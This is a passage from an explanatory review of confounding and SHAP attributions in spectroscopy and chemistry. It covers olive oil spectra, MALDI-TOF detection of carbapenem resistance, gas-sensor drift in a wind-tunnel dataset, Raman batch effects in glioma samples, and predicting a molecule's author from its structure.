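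The 2021 study had this kind of overlap. The team measured each sample 20 times and split the 540 spectra at random into training and validation sets, so a typical validation spectrum had about 15 repeats of the same vial among the training spectra. A random forest identified all three grades with 100% accuracy. In the 2026 study, the forests had to distinguish only two grades at a time but reached 90% and 80%. The preprocessing also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the 2021 accuracy may have come from recognising individual vials.

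With so few oils, luck is also a serious possibility. An accuracy of 90% on the first task means 17 correct out of 19. A classifier no better than the 63% baseline would do at least that well about 1% of the time. On the second task, 80% means 16 correct out of 20. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would get at least that many right about 5% of the time, and at least 17 right (85%) about 2% of the time. These calculations assume the samples are independent, and twin vials would make lucky results more common.

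Repeating the pixel experiment with 20 random draws doesn't help with this, because every draw uses the same oils, so the error bars show only how much the accuracy depends on the choice of pixels. A better check is to shuffle the grades among the oils, keeping vials from one bottle together, and repeat the entire procedure several hundred times. If accuracies above 85% are rare with shuffled grades, luck is an unlikely explanation.

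### Using an empty region as a control

If the first 50 pixels, which contain no chemical signal, predict the grade of unseen oils better than chance, the data contain a link between background and label, and any classifier trained on the full spectrum could exploit it. A researcher can test for this link with any type of model and without computing attributions, which would require choosing a value function, background data and an estimator.

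Above-chance accuracy in this control shows that a classifier could use a confounder in the background, but not that a forest trained on the full spectrum does. That forest might rely on chlorophyll and barely use the background. A negative result doesn't rule out confounding either, since some confounders affect only the peaks. If the LED had been slightly brighter on the day of the extra virgin measurements, those oils would show stronger fluorescence, while pixels that receive no light would stay the same.

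Standardising each spectrum can also spoil the control, because a peak then shifts all the other points, as in Blake and colleagues' artificial spectra. In a flat spectrum with a rectangular peak that covers 10% of the pixels, the empty pixels have a value of −0.33 after standardisation. If the peak covers 15%, the value is −0.42. A classifier could then use pixels that recorded no light to distinguish peak widths. Michelucci and Venturini avoided this by using raw spectra. Standardising the empty region separately would also avoid it.

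To find out where a suspicious result comes from, Michelucci and Venturini recommend four controls:

- Measure the samples in random order across the classes, so that drift cannot follow the labels.
- Repeat the measurements on several instruments and in several sessions.
- Leave out a whole instrument or session when testing, instead of single samples.
- Equalise the noise, by standardising each scan or by correcting for dark signal and stray light, and check that accuracy in the empty region collapses.

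Measuring the oils in random order is the easiest of these controls, but it has to be planned before the data are collected. It would break the link between drift and grade, though not the one between stray light and the oil's absorption. The existing oil data come from one instrument on one day, so they can't be used for a test that leaves out a session or an instrument. They can be used for the fourth control, because Venturini and colleagues also published a dark spectrum. Subtracting it from the other spectra removes the detector's fixed pattern but not a drift during the day. A forest's accuracy would hardly change, because the subtraction only shifts each pixel's threshold by a constant. A dark measurement before every vial would be more useful. If those dark spectra alone predicted the grade of the oil measured next, the link would have to come from the timing or the instrument, because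 the dark spectra contain no light from the oil.

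## Resistant bacteria: a stable attribution and a model that fails on other instruments

In *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier of bacterial spectra on instruments left out of its training, which the olive oil data did not allow. The classifier screens *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, for resistance to carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors reserve for serious infections. The usual resistance test takes 48 to 72 hours after the bacteria have grown in culture. Hospitals already record a mass spectrum within minutes to identify the species, so a classifier that could detect resistance from that spectrum would save days.

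### The model and its top-ranked feature

In MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry, a laser knocks charged proteins off a smear of bacteria, and the instrument times their flight through a tube. Lighter proteins arrive first, so the flight times give a spectrum of peaks ordered by *m/z*, the ratio of mass to charge. For a protein with a single charge, *m/z* is roughly its mass in daltons (Da).

Li and colleagues divided the range from 2,000 to 12,000 Da into bins 1 Da wide and trained a LightGBM model, which adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on 288 resistant and 1,478 susceptible isolates (bacteria grown from patients' samples), which one hospital in Sichuan had collected in 2024 and 2025 and measured on a VITEK MS instrument. The AUROC was 0.909 in cross-validation on these isolates and 0.833 on 633 isolates from 2026. With a decision threshold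 fixed in advance, the model detected 49% of the resistant isolates from 2026 and correctly classified 96% of the susceptible ones.

Three adjacent bins, at *m/z* 4517.5, 4518.5 and 4519.5, clearly ranked highest by SHAP value, followed by a pair at 2759.5 and 2760.5 and a single bin at 5938.5. The same three bins also ranked highest in the 2026 isolates. Li and colleagues have not identified the molecule that produces the signal in these bins, but they suggest the cluster as a target for further work on the mechanism.

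They then applied the model, unchanged, to spectra of 1,190 isolates that another team had measured on three other instruments.

| Instrument | What the label distinguishes | Isolates | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autof | Resistant or susceptible | 920 | 0.543 (0.506–0.579) |
| Autof | KPC enzyme or not | 997 | 0.540 (0.505–0.576) |
| Bruker | KPC enzyme or not | 821 | 0.530 (0.488–0.570) |
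| Quantof | NDM enzyme or not | 237 | 0.450 (0.377–0.520) |

KPC and NDM are two enzymes that break down carbapenems. Only the first row uses the label the model was trained on. In the other rows, an isolate whose resistance comes from a different enzyme counts as a negative, so even a perfect detector of resistance could score badly. This cannot explain the first row's AUROC, which is barely above chance.

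### Four explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues do not conclude that the instruments alone caused the model's failure, because the external isolates also came from a different bacterial population. At least four explanations fit their result.

**The masses may be shifted.** If another instrument reads every mass 2 Da too high, a peak at 4518.5 Da appears at 4520.5 Da, in a bin the model may not use. Li and colleagues cite reports that instruments differ in mass accuracy, but did not measure the shift in their own comparison. Their preprocessing aligns spectra to within 500 parts per million, which is about 2.3 Da at this mass and wider than a bin.

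A better-understood peak, at 11,109 Da, comes from a protein that some bacteria with the KPC enzyme produce. *MALDI-TOF MS-Based KPC Direct Detection from Patients' Positive Blood Culture Bottles* (2023) reports readings of this peak from 11,100 to 11,117 Da. If errors grow in proportion to mass, the equivalent spread near 4,518 Da would cover about seven bins. Despite this variation, the peak can be a dependable sign of the relevant stretch of DNA. *Use of MALDI-TOF VITEK MS for rapid and efficient identification* (2025) found the peak with a VITEK MS in every isolate known to carry that DNA.

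**The peak may mark a local strain.** Resistant bacteria in one hospital are often close relatives, because a successful strain spreads from patient to patient. Any protein variant peculiar to that strain will then predict resistance there, even if it has nothing to do with carbapenems. The best evidence for this comes from *Prediction of KPC-producing Klebsiella pneumoniae by MALDI-TOF MS* (Rodriguez-Temporal, Gutiérrez-Pareja and colleagues, 2026), which looked for dozens of previously reported resistance peaks in 435 isolates from several countries. Earlier studies had linked one of these, an unidentified peak at 4521, to resistance, to one form of KPC and to a strain called ST11. It appeared in 9% of the new isolates and had no relation to resistance. The study treated peaks up to 5 *m/z* apart as the same, so this peak could be the cluster at 4518.5, though nobody has shown that it is.

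The team that collected the external spectra also suspected that strain differences contributed to the model's failure. The title of its 2025 paper names the bacteria's varied ancestry as a limit on how well such models generalize.

**The peak may be an artefact of one instrument or one laboratory's routine.** For example, resistant isolates might go through an extra round of culture before measurement, which might change their spectra. Gato, Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Detection of Carbapenemase-Producing Klebsiella pneumoniae by MALDI-TOF Analysis of Full Spectra*, found that the culture medium decisively affected their model's predictions. Rodriguez-Temporal and colleagues found a peak at 2,980 in all the isolates they measured on one model of Bruker instrument and in none of those measured on another. The two sets also came from different hospitals, so the difference could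 reflect the instrument, the handling or the bacteria. Li and colleagues offer no evidence for or against an artefact in their own spectra.

**The peak may be a real marker that other instruments record differently.** A decision tree compares the height in a bin with a fixed threshold. If another instrument's laser brings out this protein less strongly, or its detector blurs the peak, the height can stay below the threshold in every isolate. Even repeat measurements under the same conditions can change a prediction. Rodriguez-Temporal and colleagues remeasured 20 KPC-producing isolates that their best models had missed, and at least one model then classified ten of them correctly. (They remeasured only the misses, so some of the improvement is what chance would produce anyway.)

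Li and colleagues report one comparison between instruments, using isolates that the external team had measured on two of its instruments. The median correlation between the two binned spectra was 0.89 for Autof and Bruker and 0.64 for pairs involving Quantof. They conclude that gross differences between spectra do not explain the failure. The correlation of 0.89 suggests that Autof and Bruker place the tall peaks in much the same bins. But none of the pairs includes a VITEK MS, the only instrument in the training data, and a correlation over 10,000 bins would hardly change if one modest peak moved or vanished.

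### What would tell them apart

The best next experiment, according to Li and colleagues, would be to apply one model to the same isolates measured on several instruments, which they believe nobody has yet done. It would separate the instrument from the strain, particularly if it also included outside isolates measured on a VITEK MS. The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Sichuan isolates on another instrument | Outside isolates on a VITEK MS | Further check |
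|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted masses | Model fails until someone realigns the spectra | Model works | Proteins common to all isolates land in different bins |
| Local strain | Model works | Model fails | The cluster does not predict resistance within a single strain |
| Artefact | Model fails | Model fails, unless the artefact comes with every VITEK MS | The link disappears when the laboratory remeasures all isolates identically and in random order |
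| Real marker, recorded differently | Model fails | Model works | The cluster's height still ranks isolates by resistance on the other instrument |

Two of the further checks need no new measurements. Rodriguez-Temporal and colleagues found ribosomal protein peaks near 4,497 and 4,768 in every isolate, resistant or not, so these peaks can serve as reference points on either side of the cluster. If they fall in the same bins on the VITEK MS and the Autof, a mass shift is an unlikely explanation for the model's failure. The other check is to take the tallest point within 5 Da of 4518.5 in each external spectrum and calculate the AUROC of that height alone. The AUROC depends only on the order of the heights, so a change of scale that makes the model's thresholds wrong would not affect it. A high AUROC would be good evidence for a real marker, or for a strain that both places share.

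Testing the strain explanation requires genetic data. Li and colleagues did not sequence their full cohort, so they cannot say whether the cluster separates resistant from susceptible isolates of the same strain.

When a model is tested on another instrument, success is more informative than failure. A model that still works on another instrument in another hospital probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of either setting, though the two hospitals could share a strain. A model that fails may have relied on a confounder, or on a real chemical signal whose peak appears 2 Da higher on the second instrument. Laboratories seldom run this test. *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* reviewed 23 studies that predicted antibiotic resistance in this species from such spectra, and found that most came from a single centre or a small group of affiliated hospitals.

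Rodriguez-Temporal and colleagues trained models on 81 isolates from Madrid and tested them on isolates from elsewhere. In cross-validation, the models classified 84 to 91% of the Madrid isolates correctly. On the outside isolates, the best single models detected only 41% and 54% of the KPC producers, at specificities above 90%. Adding 20 of the outside isolates to the training set improved most of the scores when models voted together, but sensitivity never rose above 72%.

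### Why the ranking stayed the same

The cluster's first place in both cohorts is much weaker evidence than a replication, because Li and colleagues computed SHAP values for the same fixed model both times, and SHAP values do not depend on the true labels. If the peak had become as common in susceptible isolates as in resistant ones by 2026, the AUROC would have dropped, but the model would still have raised its prediction whenever the peak appeared, and the cluster would still have ranked first. The unchanged ranking shows little more than that the peak still varied from isolate to isolate in 2026.

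A stronger check would be to train a second model on the 2026 isolates alone and see whether it relies on the same cluster. Even a match would not show that the cluster is chemical signal, because the 2026 isolates came from the same hospital, the same instrument and presumably many of the same strains. A confounder that persists from year to year would produce stable attributions and improve predictions in both years, so the AUROC of 0.833 is not evidence against one. Testing for a suspected confounder requires data in which it has changed, and the later cohort differed little except in date.

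Identifying the protein would not be enough either. Rodriguez-Temporal and colleagues found that ten peaks earlier studies had reported as signs of resistance were ribosomal proteins present in every isolate they tested. The bin at 5938.5 in Li's ranking probably has a similar explanation, since it matches a heat-shock protein also present in every isolate. Such a peak might still predict resistance through its height. Li and colleagues divided each spectrum by its total signal, so an extra protein in resistant bacteria makes all the other peaks look slightly smaller.

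The 11,109 Da peak shows how much work it takes to connect a peak with resistance. *Susceptibility Testing of Bacteria Using Maldi-Tof Mass Spectrometry* (2018) describes how Lau and colleagues first noticed it by comparing 19 isolates that carried the KPC gene with 19 that did not. They then transferred DNA into other bacteria and analysed the proteins to confirm which one produced the peak. It was the product of a gene next to KPC, not the enzyme that breaks down carbapenems, and bacteria can carry the KPC gene without this neighbour. In published studies, the peak's sensitivity for KPC has ranged from 28 to 99%.

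### One signal in three bins

The three bins at the top of Li's ranking almost certainly represent one peak, which may be wider than a bin or may shift by a dalton or so between spectra. Its attribution is split across the three bins, which can make the signal look weaker than it is.

Take a peak that is always copied exactly into three bins, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and an unrelated peak *z*. In the sample to be explained, all four equal 1, and their background averages are 0. Three models have learned the same thing in different ways:

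| Model | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *z* | Top-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x*₁ + 2*z* | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | *x*₁ |
| 3*x*₃ + 2*z* | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | *x*₃ |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + 2*z* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | *z* |

The attributions are marginal SHAP values. The models make identical predictions for every spectrum in which the copies agree, and in each model the copied peak contributes a total of 3, compared with 2 for *z*. But the third model's ranking puts *z* first, because each of the three copies receives only 1. With thirty copies, each would receive 0.1, and the strongest signal in the spectrum would rank among the minor features.

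Conditional SHAP assigns an attribution of 1 to each copy under all three models, because the value of any one copy determines the other two. This makes the attributions more stable, but it guarantees that credit is diluted across the copies.

In real spectra, the copies differ slightly because of noise. They are nearly tied as the best bin to split on, so changing a few isolates in the training set can change which one the algorithm picks. A retrained model may therefore rank *x*₃ first instead of *x*₁, even though what it has learned is the same. A random forest usually spreads its splits more evenly across the copies, because each split considers only a random selection of bins.

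A narrow peak whose position varies has the same effect on the averages. Suppose the peak falls in one of the three bins at random, and the model adds 3 to its output wherever the peak falls. Against a background without the peak, the occupied bin receives an attribution of 3 and the other two receive 0. Over many spectra, each bin's attribution averages 1.

A researcher can correct much of this by summing the three bins' attributions for each isolate before taking absolute values and averaging. In the example, the sum is 3 under every model. Li's cluster leads the ranking even though its attribution is split among its bins, so its combined share must be larger than any of its individual bars.

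Summing the bins' attributions afterwards can give a different total from treating the bins as one feature from the start. If a model outputs 1 only when all three bins and *z* are high, and 0 otherwise, the four features receive 1/4 each, so the bins' total is 3/4. If the three bins enter the calculation as a single feature, that feature and *z* receive 1/2 each. In such a model, dividing a peak into more bins increases the peak's total credit and reduces the credit of the features it interacts with.

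### Grouping wavelengths before the attribution

Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPCA*, group correlated features before they train the model. They use sparse principal component analysis, which replaces hundreds of wavelengths with a few components. Each component is a weighted sum of wavelengths that tend to vary together, and the sparse version sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues train a classifier on ten such components and compute a SHAP value *φₖ* for each. They then spread these values back over the spectrum:

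$$\Psi_j=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\phi_k\,|w_{kj}|$$

where *wₖⱼ* is the weight of wavelength *j* in component *k*. For a single spectrum, they map the positive and negative SHAP values separately.

They tried this on two data sets. The first has 484 Raman spectra (which record how molecules scatter laser light) of tissue from inside the cheeks of 77 patients. From these, they kept only the healthy samples and the potentially malignant lesions. The second has 5,215 spectra of light reflected from six materials found in bone surgery, such as muscle, cartilage and bone cement.

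To measure stability, they trained five models on different parts of the training data, explained all five on the same test samples and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of explanations, where 1 means identical shape:

| Data and classifier | Explanation of | Ordinary SHAP | SHAPCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheek, random forest | Whole classes | 0.72–0.76 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Cheek, random forest | Single spectra | 0.57 | 0.62 |
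| Cheek, support vector machine | Single spectra | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bone surgery, random forest | Whole classes | 0.33–0.73 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Bone surgery, random forest | Single spectra | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Bone surgery, support vector machine | Single spectra | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Bone cement had the lowest forest score, 0.33, which SHAPCA raised to 0.97. Cement reflects so much more light than living tissue that many parts of the spectrum can identify it. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the choice of individual wavelengths was close to random, much as it was among the three copies above. The SHAP values for the support vector machines also had sampling error because they came from KernelSHAP.

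Some of the improvement in stability comes from the method itself, because a SHAPCA map for a whole class can only be a mixture of ten fixed profiles, and mixtures of the same profiles tend to look alike. If the profiles were ten separate bands of equal size with random weights between 0 and 1, two unrelated maps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Zhang and colleagues also report correlations, which are harder to inflate this way. For the forests on the bone-surgery data, these are almost as high as the cosine similarities (0.95 to 0.99 for whole classes). Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how much of the stability comes from the components alone.

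SHAPCA also explains a classifier trained on components, which is slightly less accurate than the one a laboratory might already have. Training on components lowered the accuracy of the support vector machine from 76% to 68% on the cheek data and from 99% to 97% on the bone-surgery data. The forests lost only one or two percentage points. The values in the map also no longer add up to the prediction. If one component consists of the three copied bins, with its weights scaled to unit length in the usual way, each weight is 0.58. A SHAP value of 3 then becomes 1.73 in each bin, or 5.2 in total, so the map can show where the important wavelengths are but not how much they contributed.

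Other methods assign attributions to whole regions of the spectrum. In the saliva study, Contreras and colleagues set the regions in advance. Spectroscopy's *Addressing the AI Black Box Gap in Spectral Analysis* (2026) describes a newer method, GRASS, which uses a network's gradients to divide the spectrum into continuous regions and then computes a SHAP value for each. Its developers at Zhejiang Police College tested it on 3,000 Raman spectra of three pesticides and their pairwise mixtures, and the top regions closely matched the expected molecular signatures. The sampling used to estimate the SHAP values is still too slow for real-time use.

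Regions keep a broad peak in one piece but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they cannot join distant signals from one substance. Fat, for example, produces several separate Raman peaks. Similarly, in mass spectra, the protein at 11,109 Da appears again at 5,555 when it carries two charges. Components can join such signals because they group features by correlation instead of position.

Following correlation can also mislead. If most resistant isolates in a hospital belong to one strain, all the proteins peculiar to that strain rise and fall together, and a component may combine them with a real resistance marker. That component's attribution would be large and stable, and the map would highlight all of those proteins. Rossberg, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Feature Selection Approaches for Raman Spectroscopy*, warn that wavelengths can look important only because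 they vary along with the relevant ones. They also object that principal component analysis wrongly equates high variance with important information. A faint marker that matters in a few isolates may not be among the first ten components.

For Li's model, the simplest grouping would be a single feature that records the highest intensity within 5 Da of 4518.5. It would keep the peak's attribution in one feature and tolerate small errors in mass, so a model retrained with such windows might transfer better to the Autof. If the peak marks a strain found in Sichuan, the wider window will not improve transfer.

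## Gas sensors: recording order mixed into the chemical response

The gas and slow changes in the sensor alter the same reading, so a single input contains both the chemical signal and the trace of a confounder. This makes gas sensors harder to check than mass spectra, where a suspicious peak has its own bins that a researcher can inspect or remove.

An electronic nose is an array of gas sensors with a classifier that names the gas from the pattern of their readings. Most use metal-oxide sensors, according to *Physical Confounding Factors Affecting Gas Sensors Response* (Robbiani, Lotesoriere et al., 2023). In these sensors, a heater keeps a film of a metal oxide such as tin dioxide at roughly 200 to 400 °C. Oxygen from the air settles on the film and holds electrons that would otherwise carry current. When a gas such as carbon monoxide reacts with that oxygen, it frees the electrons and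 the film's resistance falls. Each type of sensor responds to many gases, but to different degrees, so ammonia and methane produce different patterns across the array.

The baseline, the sensor's reading in clean air, drifts as the film's surface rearranges with age and residues of earlier gases stick to it. Humidity, temperature and pressure also shift the baseline, and humid air weakens the response to the gas itself.

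### Ten gases in a wind tunnel

Vergara and colleagues published one of the field's most popular data sets in 2013. They placed nine boards, each with eight metal-oxide sensors, in a wind tunnel and released one of ten gases at a time. They varied the boards' distance from the source, the wind speed and the heater voltage, and repeated each combination 20 times, making 18,000 recordings over 16 months. Each recording lasts 260 seconds. The gas flows from second 20 to second 200, so the first 20 seconds record the sensors' output before the gas is released.

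In *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (2022), Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues used the recording times in the file names to reconstruct the order of the experiments. Vergara's team had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, without ever alternating them between trials. (The original description mentions a random order, which a reader could take to include the gases.) The baseline drifted between batches and so differed from gas to gas, which made the recording date the confounder.

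Dennler and colleagues then tested how well the baseline alone identifies the gas. They averaged the readings of seven sensors on one board over a tenth of a second and trained a linear support vector machine on 80% of the recordings, chosen at random. They did this separately for different moments in the recording, first with the raw readings and then after subtracting each sensor's average over the first tenth of a second.

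| Readings | Chance | Before the gas arrives | With gas present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gases, raw | 10% | 94.3% at 0 s | 100% |
| Ten gases, baseline subtracted | 10% | Chance at 0 s, clearly above chance at 5 s | Nearly 100% |
| Three gases, raw | 33% | About 75% | Hardly higher |
| Three gases, baseline subtracted | 33% | Just above chance | Just over 60% |

Subtracting the baseline is the standard remedy, but it removes only the offset at the start of each recording. The sensors kept drifting during the recording, and this drift also differed between batches. Accuracy on the ten gases rose to about 80% at 35 seconds. No gas had reached the board at 5 seconds, though some may have by 35 seconds.

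The three gases in the lower rows are methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara's team had recorded close together in time. For this test, Dennler and colleagues also left out the sensor that drifted most and switched to a board with less drift. With the baseline subtracted, accuracy now stayed near chance until the gas was released and then rose, as it should. Accuracy on the raw readings was still higher, at 75%, than on the corrected readings with gas present.

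The fall from nearly 100% to 60% does not measure how much drift had inflated the earlier result. The second board stood to one side of the plume, where it probably received less gas, and it had one fewer sensor. The subset is also small. It has 20 repeats per gas, or about 60 recordings in total, so each random test set has about 12.

Random splits made the problem worse. A recording and the ventilation before and after it take a little over eight minutes, so 20 repeats fit into three hours. The training set therefore often contained recordings made minutes before or after a test recording, and the sensors had barely drifted between them.

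Part of the baseline difference may be chemical, since Dennler and colleagues suspect that slow recovery from earlier exposures contributed to it. If the previous trial used the same gas, a trace left on the sensor could help identify the gas in the next trial. That trace comes from the right substance, but it would be useless if the gases arrived in random order.

### What the benchmark results were worth

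Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the data to classify gases, and none described subtracting the baseline. One presented a network modelled on the brain's smell circuits. Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023) reran this network in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* and found that it identified toluene recordings just as well from readings at 15 seconds, before any toluene had been released.

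In a published reply, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) accept that drift in these data is at least as large as the differences between odours. They argue that this doesn't affect their findings, because they tested whether the network could restore a single reading after they corrupted it with artificial noise. That is a fair defence of the noise removal, but it also means that the test was not good evidence that the network recognises toluene.

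Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) still used these data in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*. They trained networks on whole 260-second recordings, including the seconds before the gas, and split the recordings at random. They report an AUROC of 0.998 for telling gases in the training set from gases they had left out. But when a left-out gas was recorded in a different month, the recording date may account for part of that separation.

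### Why SHAP cannot separate gas from drift

Dennler and colleagues didn't use SHAP or any other attribution method in their reanalysis, so we can only infer what SHAP would have shown. That inference is fairly safe because it follows from the arithmetic.

Suppose one sensor's reading is *x = r + d*, where *r* is the response to the gas and *d* is the drift. For gas B, both are 0. The model is *f = x*, and half the background data come from each gas. The background average is 1.5, so the marginal SHAP value is *x* − 1.5.

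| What separates gas A from gas B | *r* for gas A | *d* for gas A | Reading *x* | Attribution to *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly drift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Only the gas response | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the first row, drift accounts for 1.0 of the attribution and the gas for 0.5. Nobody can calculate that split from *x* alone, because the sensor records only the sum.

A nonlinear model has the same problem. If the readings and labels are identical in the two situations, training produces the same model, and SHAP produces the same attributions because the model, sample and background data are the same. Conditional SHAP and exact computation don't help either. The attribution correctly shows which sensor the model used, but the researcher wanted to know what had changed that sensor's reading.

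If some sensors drift more than others, comparing their attributions might help reveal whether a classifier relies on drift, but in the wind tunnel this comparison would have been misleading. The sensor that drifted most was the TGS 2602, which its manufacturer recommends for ammonia and volatile organic compounds. Drift was also strongest where the gas was most concentrated, so exposure to the gases may have caused it. If SHAP had ranked the TGS 2602 first for ammonia, a chemist who checked the data sheet would have taken this as confirmation that the classifier used the chemical signal, even if it had used only drift.

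### Giving drift its own feature

The confounder becomes visible when the model receives the pre-exposure reading *b* as a separate feature, but the attributions can depend on how the researcher enters it. In the mostly-drift example, *b* is 2 for gas A and 0 for gas B. Three different models give the same outputs, 3 for gas A and 0 for gas B. The table shows their attributions for gas A, first with inputs *x* and *b*, then with the rise *x − b* and *b*.

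| Model | *x* | *b* | Rise *x − b* | *b*, entered with the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5*b* | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3(*x − b*) | 4.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 |

With *x* and *b* as inputs, SHAP misrepresents two of the models. It assigns zero to the baseline for the model *x*, although two thirds of that model's separation comes from drift. For the model 3(*x − b*), it assigns the baseline a large value, although this model uses *b* only to subtract the drift and is the only model that relies purely on the gas. When the inputs are the rise and the baseline, the attribution to the baseline matches each model's dependence on drift.

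This works only to the extent that drift is a constant offset. In the wind-tunnel data, the rise still contained the drift that built up during the recording. Humidity is a different problem because it changes the size of the gas response as well as the starting point.

Time and humidity can also be separate inputs. In the wind tunnel, the date alone would have been almost enough to identify the gas, because the batches rarely overlapped. A high attribution to the date would show that the model used this link, but not that a second model, trained without the date, relies on drift. A table of gases by date reveals the link without a model.

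Rahman, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Invariant Representation Learning (CIRL) for Robust Olfaction with Scarce Aroma Sensor Data*, recorded humidity on a separate channel and used that recording to remove the effect of humidity from the features their network learned. Their sensors were polymer and carbon films, not metal oxides. Accuracy improved by 10 to 15% on three data sets. In one of these, the task was to distinguish breath samples taken before a peppermint capsule from samples taken after it. Because the "after" samples were always recorded later, sensor drift could still correlate with the label even with the effect of humidity removed.

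### Training on the seconds before the gas

A simpler control is to train only on the pre-exposure period, as Dennler and colleagues did. The gas has not yet arrived, so above-chance accuracy on held-out recordings means that something other than the gas reveals the label. The 94.3% accuracy is much stronger evidence of a confounder than any SHAP ranking of the seven sensors could have been. Chemists can run a similar control on molecules by training a model only on who made each compound.

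Like the empty region of the olive oil spectra, this control shows what a classifier could exploit, but not whether a particular classifier exploits it. To test an existing model, a researcher could take a recording of gas A, subtract its baseline, add the baseline of a gas B recording and rerun the prediction. If the prediction changes to gas B, the model relies on the baseline. SHAP can also help if the inputs are whole time series, because readings from the first 20 seconds cannot contain a response to the gas just released, so any attribution to them must have another source. Low attribution to those readings would not rule out reliance on drift, since the same drift is present in every later reading.

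To avoid this problem, Dennler and colleagues recommend recording the gases in random order, as do Michelucci and Venturini. Dennler and colleagues also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and logging temperature, humidity and time. Where random order is impractical, they suggest recording each gas in several batches and testing on batches kept out of training.

An older data set from Vergara's group, which covers six gases in ten batches over 36 months, allows such a test. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), classifiers trained on nine batches scored between 85% and 89% on the tenth. As with the bacterial model that failed on other instruments, the shortfall of 11 to 15 percentage points could come from reliance on a confounder or from drift that distorted a gas response the classifiers had learned correctly.

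### Two brain tumours and a batch effect

Raman spectra can contain a similar mixture. In *Deep learning mitigates batch effects in Raman spectroscopy*, Sjöberg, Lita and colleagues (2026) studied about 300,000 spectra of glioma, a type of brain tumour, from 46 patients. They began with two samples, HF-1887 and HF-2070, both from tumours with a mutation in the IDH1 gene. Even after they removed the broad background beneath the peaks, a network with only 665 parameters learned to tell which sample a spectrum came from, with an AUROC of 1.0.

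Sjöberg and colleagues call this a batch effect, a difference caused by how the samples were prepared or measured rather than by the tumours. Across all 46 samples, a larger network identified the correct sample for 68% of the raw spectra, compared with about 2% for guessing. It also predicted whether the tumour had the IDH1 mutation with about 85% accuracy.

To remove the batch effect, they put a layer in front of the network that multiplies the intensity at each wavenumber by a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternated between two steps:

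- With the weights fixed, the network learned to predict both the sample and the mutation.
- With the network fixed, the weights changed so as to make the sample harder to predict and the mutation easier.

They then trained a new network on the reweighted spectra. Its accuracy fell to 12% in predicting the sample but only to 81% in predicting the mutation. About 390 of the 1,738 wavenumbers kept an appreciable weight.

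The small drop in accuracy on the mutation after the correction is encouraging, but spectra from every sample were in both the training and the test data, so the network could have predicted mutation status by recognising the sample. If it recognised 68% of the spectra and guessed the rest at random, it would get 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5, or 84%, of the mutations right, almost exactly the accuracy before the correction. The same calculation after the correction gives 56%, so recognising the exact sample cannot explain the 81% accuracy. The network could still have narrowed a spectrum down to a few samples that share a mutation status. Only a test on new patients would rule this out, and Sjöberg and colleagues held out no patients in either comparison because their measure of the batch effect needs every sample in the training data.

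The earlier study of these spectra by Lita, Sjöberg and colleagues (2024) did keep each sample's spectra together when splitting the data. Its best model predicted the mutation with an average AUROC of 0.82, ranging from 0.66 to 0.94 across five splits, so some of the signal seems to carry over to other tumours.

The separation of HF-1887 from HF-2070 could also reflect biology, since the samples come from different people and tumours with the IDH1 mutation vary. Lita and colleagues place HF-2070 in a more aggressive subtype and report that Raman spectra can distinguish it from a milder one. But they discarded HF-1887 as "potentially corrupted" because its spectra differed so much from the rest, which makes an artefact quite likely for this pair. The small network's result can't show which explanation is right, because its thousands of training spectra came from only two samples, and any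 consistent difference between those two would have been enough to separate them.

Measuring several slides of each tumour, prepared separately and scanned on different days, would help to distinguish between the explanations. A difference that recurs across a tumour's slides is probably biological, and one that varies with the scanning day is not. Without such repeats, an algorithm that suppresses whatever identifies a sample will suppress some biology too, and Sjöberg and colleagues concede that theirs may have removed too much. The weights have the same limitation as SHAP on a gas sensor. If a tumour's chemistry and a slide's artefact both change the intensity at a wavenumber, changing its weight strengthens or weakens both effects together.

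## Molecules from the literature: predicting activity from who made the compound

In a gas sensor, drift and the response to the gas add up to a single reading. In a molecule, the trace of a confounder can extend over dozens of features, each of them a real piece of chemical structure. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, studied one such confounder, the laboratory that made the compound. They trained a classifier to guess who had published a molecule, and found that its guesses predicted drug activity about as well as the molecule's structure did. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners.)

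### Guessing the author

The molecules came from ChEMBL, which links each measurement to a publication. Blevins and Quigley kept the 1,815 authors with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules, most of whom were presumably heads of laboratories. A LightGBM model took each molecule's 2,048-bit fingerprint and returned a probability for every author. No scaffold (a molecule's rings and the chains that connect them) appeared in both the training and the test data.

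The model's first guess was correct for 27% of the test molecules, and a correct name was among its top five for 60% and its top ten for 68%. Guessing from how often each author appears would give 0.03%, 0.15% and 0.33%. Any of a paper's authors counted as correct, so the model didn't have to tell close collaborators apart. Some laboratories are much easier to recognise than others. The model identified Carrie Haskell-Luevano for 75.5% of her held-out molecules, many of which are large rings of unusual amino acids that few other groups make.

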